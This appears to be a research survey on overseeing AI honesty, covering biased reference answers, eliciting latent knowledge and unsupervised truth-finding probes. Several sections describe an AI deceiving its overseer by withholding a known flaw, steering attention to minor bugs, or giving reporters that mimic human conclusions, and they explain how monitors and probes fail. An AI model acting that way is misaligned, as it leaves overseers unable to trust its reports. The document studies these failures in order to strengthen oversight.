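Corrections for random error don't help much when the reference answers repeat the model's mistakes. One such correction failed when researchers drew the wrong reference answers from those mistakes, even though they gave it the true error rates. The correction requires information about which answers are likely to be wrong, and an overall rate doesn't provide it.

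### The same decisions scored against two references

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how far a verdict on AI assistance can depend on the reference. Hungarian high-school students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI classifier, at least four weeks apart. Half used the AI in the first session. Of the 68 students who enrolled, 51 completed both sessions.

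In the AI session, students first made their own diagnosis, then saw the classifier's answer, its confidence and a heat map, and gave a final diagnosis. The researchers wanted the classifier to be believable but fallible, so they chose images on which it matched the public database's labels 70% of the time. It had learned from other images in the same database.

Measured against those public labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the original labels. After discussing their disagreements, they placed 23 of the 50 in an indeterminate grade between healthy and diseased. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% without the AI to 80.8% with it, which was not significant in the main analysis, though there was a significant effect in a secondary test.

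The higher percentages don't mean the students did well. Of the 27 remaining images, 21 showed disease, so answering "osteoarthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased knees equal weight, rose from 76.4% to 81.0%.

Most of the difference came from dropping the 23 indeterminate images rather than from changing the labels on the other 27, where the original labels also gave only a small, non-significant gain. On the indeterminate images, the AI had moved students towards the database's labels, and seeing its answer raised their score by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 on the others. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as either all healthy or all diseased, the gain was not significant.

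The classifier also didn't seem to share the database's particular errors. It matched the database's label on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, compared with 82% of the other 22. So the study isn't an example of the 46-point illusion in the table above. It shows the simpler problem that an apparent benefit can come mostly from cases where the right answer is in doubt.

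Baltay and colleagues don't claim that their panel was closer to the truth. Its members agreed only slightly on the exact grades before they conferred, and they graded more severely on average than the database did. An expert consensus is also a reference answer, and a later section covers its strengths and weaknesses. The study does establish that the same decisions by the same people can produce a significant benefit or a doubtful one, depending on which answers the researchers count and how.

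### How few true answers will do

An overseer could try to combine the two kinds of reference, using a few true answers to correct a large number of cheap, unreliable ones. The standard method has three steps:

- collect a judge's verdicts on the AI's answers to a large set of questions, and average them;
- for a small random sample, find the true verdicts as well, and measure how far the judge's average is off;
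- subtract that error from the large average.

Using a judge can reduce the number of true answers the overseer needs, and the result is unbiased however bad the judge is. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the AI, no unbiased method can cut that number by more than half. This holds however many verdicts the judge gives, as long as the overseer randomly chooses which questions to check against true answers.

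The correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones limits how useful the judge's verdicts can be. They help at most as much as multiplying the number of true answers by 1/(1 − ρ²). When the AI is at least as accurate as the judge, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed 2.

If an AI is right about 80% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,000 true answers. Using a judge no better than the AI could reduce that number to 500 at best. On two standard benchmarks, the reduction was usually smaller than the theory allows, and a yes-or-no judge cut the number by more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

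A judge can agree with the truth very often and still be of little use. If the AI is right on 95% of questions, a judge who approves every answer is also right 95% of the time but catches none of the errors.

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When checking is much easier, as with a working attack that the overseer can run, the judge can be more accurate than the AI and reduce the number of true answers needed by far more than half. But the theorem does apply when a human judges a superhuman AI on questions where checking is as hard as answering. The judge's opinion can halve the number of true answers needed there, and the overseer may have none.

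### No reference answer at all

An overseer with neither the true answers nor a substitute for them could still look for deception in the AI's message and whatever evidence anyone can check. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) analyses a penalty for deception judged in this way. Its model is about people and organisations, such as managers reporting to investors, but it shows what is lost when nobody can see the facts.

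A job application serves as an illustration. An applicant has some true value θ to an employer, and knows a noisy signal of it, s, which can be thought of as their real ability. Their credentials show s + x, where x is the mismatch between credentials and ability, such as an unlucky set of exam results. The applicant knows both s and x and sends a message m. The employer reads it and forms an estimate P(m) of the applicant's value. The applicant's payoff is

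P(m) − (c/2)(m − s − x)² − (d/2)(P(m) − E[θ | s])²

The first term is the benefit of being thought valuable. The second is the lying cost, which grows with the distance between the message and what the credentials literally support. The third is the deception cost, which grows with the distance between the employer's estimate and the applicant's own best estimate, E[θ | s]. The constants c and d weight the two costs. The deception cost uses the applicant's own belief as the standard, just as the accuracy test uses the AI's credence.

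The employer expects applicants to exaggerate and discounts for it, so only x is misleading. If applicants face only a lying cost, they stick to their credentials apart from the usual exaggeration, and the employer learns nothing about ability beyond what the credentials show. A deception cost gives an able applicant with poor grades a reason to claim more than the grades support, and a weak applicant with lucky grades a reason to claim less, so the messages reflect ability more closely.

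The paper's formulas show how much this can help. If c and all three variances (of θ, of the noise in s, and of x) are 1, the employer's uncertainty about θ, measured as a variance, is 1 before reading the message. The message reduces it to 0.67 with no deception cost and to 0.52 with a deception cost of weight d = 10, which is close to the 0.50 that would remain if the employer knew s directly.

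#### When the enforcer cannot see the facts

That penalty requires someone to know s, or to learn enough about θ later to work out how misleading the message was. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an enforcer who sees only the message and the credentials. The best such an enforcer can do is to compare the employer's estimate with the estimate that the message and credentials together would support. The deception cost becomes

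(d/2)(P(m) − E[θ | s + x, m])²

By Proposition B.3 in their paper, the sender's message then depends only on s + x. The proof compares two applicants with identical credentials, one able but unlucky, the other weak but lucky. Any given message would bring them the same benefit, the same lying cost and, now, the same deception cost, because none of these depends on s except through s + x. Each applicant has a single best message, so they send the same one.

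The employer therefore learns nothing beyond the credentials. In the numerical example, the remaining uncertainty is 0.67 for every value of d, the same as with no deception penalty. Applicants never incur the penalty, even when their credentials give a badly wrong impression, because the employer's estimate always matches the one the enforcer would have reached.

In the software update example, s corresponds to the AI's private analysis and s + x to the evidence that people can check. If that evidence looked reassuring, an AI that had found a flaw and an AI that had found none would face the same penalty for sending the same message. An auditor with only the transcript and the checkable evidence therefore could not give the AI that found the flaw a reason to report it.

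#### What the result leaves open

The proposition covers a narrow case in which noise is normally distributed, penalties are quadratic, and both the sender's strategy and the receiver's interpretation are linear. The sender always wants the receiver's estimate to be higher, and the receiver understands the sender's incentives. Bertomeu and Cheynel call this an extreme case, and the proposition doesn't cover equilibria in which messages work differently.

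The more important limit is that the proof fails as soon as the enforcer has any evidence that separates s from x. An employer might set a practical test that an able applicant with poor grades would pass. For the software update, a later break-in or a second analysis independent of the first would provide such evidence. Even noisy evidence could help, because an able applicant and a weak one with the same credentials would then expect different penalties.

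The enforcer could also try to learn s itself. In the main version of the model, the deception penalty works because it compares the receiver's estimate with the sender's private belief. For an AI, learning s would mean finding out what it believes without relying on the message it chose to send.

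## Eliciting what the AI believes

An AI that persuades an overseer to worry about a software update may itself believe the update is safe. To detect this, the overseer needs to learn the AI's actual credence, which may differ from the one it reports. Researchers call this task eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but may not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes the problem and a way that each method it considers could fail. The problem was still open in 2026.

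### The guarded diamond

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by controlling many sensors and machines. Part of the AI is a predictor that, given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good to them.

Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The video shows a diamond on its pedestal if the plan keeps the diamond safe, but also if the plan lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen showing the old view in front of the camera. The predictor seems to have the missing information, since it forecast the video by working out what would happen in the room.

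More cameras would expose simple tricks, but a capable enough AI might find a plan that makes the diamond look safe on every camera. Christiano and colleagues instead propose adding a reporter, a part of the model that developers train to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

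### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. Developers reward the reporter for matching people's answers and hope it will then answer truthfully about plans that nobody can follow.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's model of what is happening into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the planned actions, and gives that answer.

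| What happens | What people would conclude | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

People can correctly label the safe diamond and the clumsy theft, and the reporters give the same answers in both cases. The reporters' answers differ only for the perfect fake, which people would label wrongly.

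Training on correct labels therefore doesn't favour the translator, while any mistaken labels favour the simulator, which copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think developers can limit this damage, for instance by penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and by training another AI to point out how people might be mistaken. They estimate that if an honest reporter took 10,000 examples to train, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable.

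*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves versions of both points. In its example, which is close to the software update, engineers label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from the labels. If the engineers' mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, every model that performs optimally under all conditions will predict the engineers' verdicts instead of giving its own. If the engineers make no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code, training may still produce a model that predicts their verdicts.

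That second case means we can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't make dishonesty likely. It also applies only to training methods that don't favor some equally capable models over others. A method that examined both a model's answers and how it reached them might avoid this problem.

### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it fails. One plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that keeps working no matter how capable AI becomes. In the breaker's worlds, the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Each fills in the variables they can observe and infers the rest.

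One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will think nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the wrong answer and loses reward.

The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, one who checks all 100. This reporter gets the operator's cases right because the operator used only ideas that a human could have. It would still miss an attack that corrupted the camera's memory through a transistor effect that no human knows about.

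The builder can respond by using AI assistants to improve what humans know. The assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that people could label much harder cases. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and that methods for supervising them, such as debate, work.

The breaker objects that this may cost too much. The predictor gained its knowledge through gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Science advances by steps that people can follow, and gradient descent may reach some knowledge with far fewer resources. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might cost far less to train than one that can also explain why. ARC wants a method that costs little more than training the AI alone, since developers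 might not use one that costs much more. Within that limit, the predictor may still know things that the assisted humans don't. A reporter that simulates those humans would get every label right but miss any theft that relied on something they didn't know.

Another proposal is for developers to skip the explanations and search directly for the change to people's model of the world that most improves their predictions of the video. People would then label cases using the improved model. This search could be as efficient as the one that produced the predictor, but the best model for predicting video may have no variable for "diamond". It might describe only atoms, or use abstractions that nobody would recognise. People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

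This is an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues think that people with enough time might recognise which parts of the alien model correspond to a diamond. But they could not describe how people would tell a correct match from a wrong one, and a careless search for a match could turn up a human simulator again.

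*Natural Latents* (2025) works out conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. It also points to signs that concepts often overlap: people can communicate, today's neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and different networks seem to arrive at similar structures. These signs make it more plausible that an AI has a concept of a diamond, but they are weaker evidence about AI concepts that humans lack.

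*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that the human simulator remains a possible outcome even when the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, developers could try to penalise features that a human simulator would have and a direct translator wouldn't. Christiano and colleagues examined five such penalties and found a way each could fail.

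| What developers penalise | Why it might deter a human simulator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | With a very large predictor, translation may be more complex still |
| Computing time | It has to run through human reasoning for each question | The human reasoning that the training cases require may be cheap |
| Use of the predictor's later calculations | It needs the finished video | The predictor may establish early on that people will be fooled |
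| Working with many different predictors | It needs only a video, which any predictor supplies | It can memorise its own predictor and give nonsense for the rest |
| Inconsistency between cases | It makes up each story separately | It can learn to pass the checks that people are able to run |

The penalty on later calculations can lead to such a failure. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to see a safe diamond, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early does best by replying "safe" at that point.

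The penalty on computing time seemed more promising. The predictor has already done most of the computation that a direct translator needs, and Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that translating would be faster on some set of training cases.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample already published, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC described new or harder counterexamples to the main groups of winning proposals.

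Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers carry real information about the room, so they should help more than a human simulator's. But a human simulator could encode the same information in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about the far side of the moon.

Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. In a series of thefts, the screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing. The situation in the room has barely changed, so a direct translator keeps answering "stolen", while a human simulator switches abruptly to "safe". But it is hard to measure whether a change is small. If the predictor describes the room in something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters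 the description but greatly changes the room it describes.

Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that an honest reporter would need only a small adjustment each time. That could fail if the predictor developed a completely new way of making predictions alongside the old one. The reporter would then need a new translation, and a human simulator might be simpler to add.

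These counterexamples describe failures that could happen, but none shows that ordinary training does produce human simulators. The experiments in the next section address that question.

### Where the theory stands

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved on to a more basic problem. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC changed direction in 2025 towards the concrete goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.

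Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives his own view of its plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically by analysing the algorithm it has learned, without waiting for a failure to turn up in tests. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. For one simple type of network with random inputs, ARC can already estimate the average output more efficiently than by sampling.

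Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, is the part of the plan closest to the diamond problem. Winer lists it as optional and mostly on hold, and writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He also considers it a real technical problem to distinguish an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think so. This problem is very close to the one the accuracy test is supposed to solve, and it belongs to the part of ARC's agenda that he thinks is most neglected.

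*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. ARC had received similar ideas for its prize and objected that a model can learn what each grade of evaluator would approve without ever seeing an ideal one, so its behaviour when told the evaluator is ideal is unpredictable. In 2026 Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to problems that have public benchmarks.

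### What each reporter does to the accuracy test

In the earlier example, the AI has a credence of 0.10 that the flaw exists but has persuaded the overseer to raise theirs from 0.30 to 0.80. The overseer now asks a reporter for r, the credence used to score this change.

| Reporter | r | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator that takes the AI's message into account | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| Human simulator that ignores the AI's message | 0.30 | −0.25 |
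| Direct translator | 0.10 | −0.45 |

If a human simulator models someone who reasons like the overseer, it returns one of the overseer's own credences, so the test passes either every change in belief or none. If it models someone better informed, the test approves whatever would convince that person. Developers who rewarded an AI for passing the test would be training it to be convincing.

The overseer can't find out which reporter they have by trying it on updates with known flaws, because both kinds get those right.

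The table also assumes that the reporter gives a credence instead of a plain yes or no. Developers can encourage a model to state its credences by rewarding it according to a strictly proper scoring rule, but they can compute the reward only when they know the answer. On other questions they have to hope that the training generalizes, and the same ambiguity returns. A reporter could learn to give the probability that an update has a flaw, or the probability that someone will eventually find one. These would score equally well if people eventually found every flaw in the training examples, but they differ when only the AI could find the flaw.

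### Why not just ask?

A direct translator makes the accuracy test work as well as the AI's knowledge allows. But it seems to make the test unnecessary, because the overseer could ask whether the update has a flaw and adopt the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the aim of this research as an AI that people can simply ask.

The formula supports this redundancy argument, because the expected gain is largest when the overseer's credence matches the AI's, and asking a direct translator gives them that credence. So for any question the overseer asks it, nothing that passes the test can be better than the answer they already have.

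The argument holds only if the overseer thinks to ask. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.90 in the flaw and doesn't mention it. The overseer stays at 0.30, so there is no change to test and nothing to prompt a question. With a direct translator, someone could calculate the expected gain the AI withheld, which is (0.90 − 0.30)², or 0.36. Instead of relying on the overseer to ask one question at a time, an automatic check could put a long list of standard questions to the reporter and use this formula to flag the largest gaps between its answers and the overseer's credences, though somebody would have to write the list.

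An AI can also mislead through its choice of topic. Suppose it tells the overseer about ten real cosmetic bugs and raises their credence in each from 0.30 to 0.80, for a total gain of 4.5. If the overseer spends the week on those bugs and never considers the security flaw, the test still scores the AI highly because it counts every question equally. Weighting the questions by importance would help, but the weights depend on what the overseer cares about, and a reporter that is honest about software doesn't supply them.

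A conversation can also change beliefs about subjects that nobody raised. A warning about one update might convince the overseer that the supplier is dishonest, or that a competitor's product is safe. To detect this, someone would have to measure the overseer's credences on related questions before and after the conversation and compare them with the reporter's answers. A company whose AI talks to millions of people might do this for a sample of conversations, since most users won't question a reporter themselves.

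So even with a direct translator, the test is useful for finding where people's beliefs have drifted from the AI's. The overseer can then close those gaps by asking the AI what it believes.

An audit can cover only questions that people know how to ask. Christiano and colleagues aim for "narrow elicitation", which means getting honest answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking and have a clear right answer. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain influence his choice. They would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because people don't expect a deeper one and may lack the concepts for it. For similar reasons, they leave subtle manipulation out of scope and sketch a separate proposal for it, which a later section covers.

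#### Honest mistakes

A direct translator removes insincerity but not the AI's sincere mistakes, such as a credence of 0.90 in a flaw that doesn't exist.

This problem is easy to miss in the vault example because the predictor has to get the video right and could hardly do so without tracking the diamond. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs that together suggest a model knows a fact, including that the fact has observable effects and that tracking it helped the model perform better in training. A flaw that no attacker ever exploits may have no observed effects, so training might never have corrected the AI's opinion about such flaws. A direct translator would report that opinion anyway.

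### Whether there is a belief to report

An AI might also have no definite credence for a reporter to translate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is hard to tell what a language model believes, and that in the worst case there may be no fact about what it believes. They show that a prompt meant to make a model lie sometimes appears to change its beliefs instead. A model that seems to be deceiving someone may also be playing a character. If so, an AI that gives the flaw a credence of 0.10 in one conversation and 0.90 in another might not be insincere in either.

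A model's credences may be inconsistent even within one conversation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models' reported credences violate basic axioms of probability. Such inconsistency can change the test's result. Suppose an AI gives 0.70 to "the update has a flaw" and 0.50 to "the update has no flaw". If we take r from the first answer, it is 0.70, and the overseer's move from 0.30 to 0.80 passes with an expected gain of 0.15. If we instead subtract the second answer from 1, r is 0.50, and the same move fails with an expected gain of −0.05.

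More capable models seem to be more consistent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models' answers pass checks for consistent beliefs more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examined whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do. The study used three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a deduction game is the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions produced the higher result. Each kind had 500 cases, and the model received 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds.

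Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers about a case to infer a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Inferring a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions, and the probabilities that capable models stated outright were fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

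This is good evidence that a capable model can have something that works like a credence, at least on yes-or-no questions of these kinds. An overseer would still have to decide when to measure it, because Smolin and Wilder found that the inferred belief changes as a model reasons.

Consistency also isn't enough to identify the belief the accuracy test needs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Herrmann and Levinstein, proposes four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief: it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. They warn that many internal structures could satisfy coherence alone. A human simulator could be perfectly coherent. If a model answered every question about an update with what a person would conclude, one number per update would predict all its answers,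 but that number would be the person's credence.

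## Experiments in finding true answers without labels

Consistency can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator, but researchers can test which of the two their methods tend to find. They take questions with known answers, hide some or all of the answers from the method, and then use the hidden answers to score its results. Unsupervised elicitation gives the method no answers, while easy-to-hard generalization gives it answers only to easy questions.

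### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced the best-known early method, contrast-consistent search. It works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing text, and it relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It has four steps:

- take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No";
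- run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer;
- subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from each "No" version, so that the difference between the two words drops out;
- search for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ with the lowest possible loss.

The loss, averaged over all the questions, is

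(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that without the second term, a direction could reach a loss of zero by giving 0.5 to everything. With the second term, a pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of only 0.05.

Reversing a consistent direction leaves the loss unchanged, so the search doesn't determine which end means "true". A few questions with known answers would settle that. A bigger problem is that other properties besides truth also flip when you negate a statement. If people would agree that an update has a flaw, they would disagree that it has none, so a direction that tracks human opinion also makes the first term zero.

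The second term can even make the loss lower for human opinion than for the AI's belief. Suppose the AI's credence in the flaw is 0.10, but anyone who read its warning would be certain of the flaw. A direction that tracks the AI's credence then has a loss of 0.01, while one that tracks human opinion has a loss of zero. Because certainty lowers the loss whether or not it is warranted, the resulting probabilities are also a poor choice for r, the credence that the accuracy test needs.

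Something like this happened in a 2023 demonstration by Farquhar and co-workers, described in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The search labelled statements by whether they agreed with a character in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this can happen because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

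### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization adds a second requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a whole set of claims at once and look for labels that the model could predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

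where α sets the balance between the two parts. One of their illustrations has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Ruling out contradictions leaves one true claim in each pair. Of the remaining possibilities, the model finds it most likely that honesty and correct code are the harmless options, because each judgement supports the other under a single idea of harmlessness.

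A thousand claims have too many possible labellings to score them all, so the method searches for one with a high score. It starts with about eight random labels. Then it repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that is most likely according to the model given the other labelled claims, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck early, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search goes on. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

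They then trained Llama models on the labels and compared them with models trained on the best labels available. For the task of comparing replies, the best labels were crowdworkers' judgements. For every other task, they were correct answers.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Best available labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
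| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog task most resembles an overseer's problem, because people are bad at it. Five annotators got about 60% right, and a model that had learned to copy them would have scored about the same, but the model scored 80%. This is evidence that elicitation without labels can produce answers more accurate than human judgement. The result on misconceptions also counts against the idea that these methods just return popular opinion, although a well-informed person could have answered those questions.

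Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as a chat assistant. On average, it matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The judge was another AI model's scoring system, so this result is weaker evidence about truth than the ones in the table.

The researchers also invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involved the sun. The method can only recover a concept that is already prominent in the model, so an overseer who uses it has to hope that the prominent concept is truth.

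*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that internal coherence maximization, debate and several related methods all favour answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. On this account, the missing supervision comes from pretraining, when the model learned to predict huge amounts of text. People wrote much of that text, and a mistake they make consistently could be as coherent as the truth.

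Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was exactly as accurate as their method's own but had its errors scattered at random, and the model did worse with it. They suspect that the method's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, an overseer who used those labels to judge the same AI's influence would have a reference that shares the AI's errors.

### Easier questions and weaker teachers

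Easy-to-hard generalization uses true answers about simpler material. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge maths solutions and computer commands. The approach works if the model represents truth the same way for both kinds of statement. It can fail if "what a careful person would say" fits the labels on the easy statements as well as truth does, which is the case for any question people can answer.

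Weak-to-strong training, which another group led by Collin Burns studied in 2023, uses labels for the hard questions themselves, but these come from a weaker source, such as a smaller model or fallible people. The aim is for the stronger model to recognise the concept behind the labels and apply it better than its teacher did, but it may also learn the teacher's mistakes.

The blog task gives a small example of weak teaching. Annotators labelled 48 pairs of posts with 53.8% accuracy, and Wen and colleagues gave these labels to the model as examples. The model did worse with these examples than with internal coherence maximization, which Wen and colleagues describe as a special case of weak-to-strong training that ignores the weak labels.

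### Stress tests

Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks may make these methods look better than they are. Benchmarks usually have a balanced mix of true and false claims, a definite answer to every question, and no feature more prominent than truth. The researchers built datasets that each lack one of these properties and used them to test a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters.

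Some methods were prompts. The simplest asked the model directly. Another fed the model's earlier answers back to it as examples over several rounds, as a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less compute. Other methods were probes, including contrast-consistent search, the easy-to-hard probe, and one that used the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" versions differed most. The researchers also tried combining supervised and unsupervised training, and pooling the outputs of 128 or 256 probes. For comparison, they ran versions that had the true labels.

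#### Features more prominent than truth

In the first test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. The grouping technique from *Cluster-norm* made no appreciable difference to the probes misled by the professor's endorsement.

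The professor's opinion acted as a human simulator. It was a human view that the model could easily represent, and it switched cleanly between the two answers. The researchers could detect the loss of accuracy only because they had made the professor unreliable. If the professor had been right about every problem in the dataset, a method that followed the professor would have scored perfectly, and nobody would have noticed that it was following the professor until the professor was wrong.

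A second dataset, with no planted feature, consisted of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods correctly followed political leaning. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the pooled probes built from the directions of greatest difference still matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a similar test with comments from a news site, methods meant to find sexually explicit comments tended to find toxic ones instead, and only the prompt that reused earlier answers clearly avoided this.

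#### Unbalanced data

An overseer looking for security flaws will mostly have sound updates to train on. This is a problem for contrast-consistent search, which subtracts the average of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and does the same for the "No" versions. If every claim in the set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction should remove the information about truth along with the difference in wording. As expected, the method did much worse on maths solutions that were all correct. Surprisingly, it did as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect, which the researchers could not explain.

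They also tested sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method gave a randomly chosen safe sequence a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which wasn't trained on these sequences, scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

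The 0.87 result is encouraging because a probe trained on comparisons of numbers mostly distinguished safe commands from malicious ones. But the same method did poorly on a smaller model, where contrast-consistent search scored 0.75 with balanced data.

#### Questions with no determinate answer

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

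Their measure is half the variance of the maths scores divided by the variance of the pooled scores. It approaches 1 when the political scores cluster in the middle, and equals 0.5 when the two sets of scores look the same. Every method stayed below 0.6, including some that separated correct from incorrect solutions well. An overseer using these methods would get confident verdicts on questions that the model couldn't answer, with nothing to distinguish them from the other verdicts.

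#### How far the failures generalize

No technique was reliable on any of the three challenges. The exceptions came from different methods: pooled probes on political statements, reused answers on news comments, and the easy-to-hard probe on malicious commands, so an overseer couldn't have known in advance which to use.

Better results may be possible, because the study used models from 2024 that answered without reasoning first, and it didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. Its mixture of maths and politics was also artificial enough that some methods mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart. But the methods could do worse on a deceptive AI, which might try to interfere with them, as none of the models in the study did.

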